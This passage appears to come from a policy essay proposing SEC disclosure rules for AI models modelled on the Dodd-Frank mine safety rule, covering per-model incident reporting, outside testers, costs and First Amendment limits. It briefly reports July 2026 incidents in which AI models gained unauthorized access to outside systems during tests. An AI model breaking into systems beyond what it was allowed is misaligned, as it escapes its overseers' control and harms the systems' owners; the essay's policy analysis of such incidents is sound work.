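A disclosure item based on the mine rule could reveal more about individual AI models. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, mine owners must report on each mine separately, using its official identification number. So a company cannot use a good average to hide a dangerous mine. The table shows how lawmakers might adapt the rule to AI models.

| What mine owners report | A possible equivalent for AI | Who would supply the facts |
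| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate record for each mine | A separate record for each model and version | The developer |
| Serious violations found by federal inspectors | Serious failures found in outside audits | Independent auditors, under Illinois law from 2028 |
| Deaths at each mine | Deaths and other serious incidents involving each model | The developer, partly from its reports to state authorities |
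| An order to clear a mine, within four business days | The withdrawal of a model because of serious danger, within four business days | The developer |

The SEC has few experts on AI, but it can require safety disclosures without doing inspections itself. It requires mining companies to report what federal inspectors found, and it expected compliance to cost little because the companies would only be repeating those findings. AI has no equivalent federal inspectors, so the SEC would have to rely largely on developers and state authorities.

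California and New York mostly count incidents that killed or injured someone, so a table using their definitions might have left out all the break-ins of July 2026. Congress could instead require developers to count every case in which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside system.

Congress would also have to decide how to treat outside testers. Mine owners do not have to report citations that inspectors issue to independent contractors. Under a similar exception, a developer could leave out accidents that happened while another company was running its tests. Anthropic's July incidents occurred in tests that involved an outside partner.

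Detailed safety results could help attackers, especially results showing which requests got past a model's safeguards. The number, dates and severity of incidents would reveal much less to attackers, but also less to safety researchers. A workable disclosure item might require companies to put these basic facts in the public filing and give the technical details only to regulators.

Some critics object to using investors' filings for anything other than informing investors. *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors* (Burton, 2016) makes this objection to the mine rule, among others. The mine study gives the objection some support, because shareholders probably bore much of the cost of lower productivity while miners got most of the safety benefit. For Anthropic, a cost of 0.9% of revenue would be about $720 million a year at October's rate. Whether that is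 too much depends on how much such a rule would reduce the risk to everyone else, which nobody can yet measure.

### Free speech and the climate rule

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. The SEC's rule on minerals that finance war in and around Congo also came from the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of that rule but would not let the SEC make companies state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free".

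In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts are usually more willing to accept a duty to publish plain, uncontroversial facts, so a requirement to report the number of break-ins would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to rate a model's safety or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

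The SEC can stop supporting a rule even if it survives in court. The SEC adopted a rule on climate disclosures in March 2024 and suspended it the next month after opponents sued. In March 2025, after a change of president, it voted to stop defending the rule in court. Congress never specifically ordered those disclosures, but it did write the mine disclosures into law, so the SEC cannot abolish the mine disclosures by itself.
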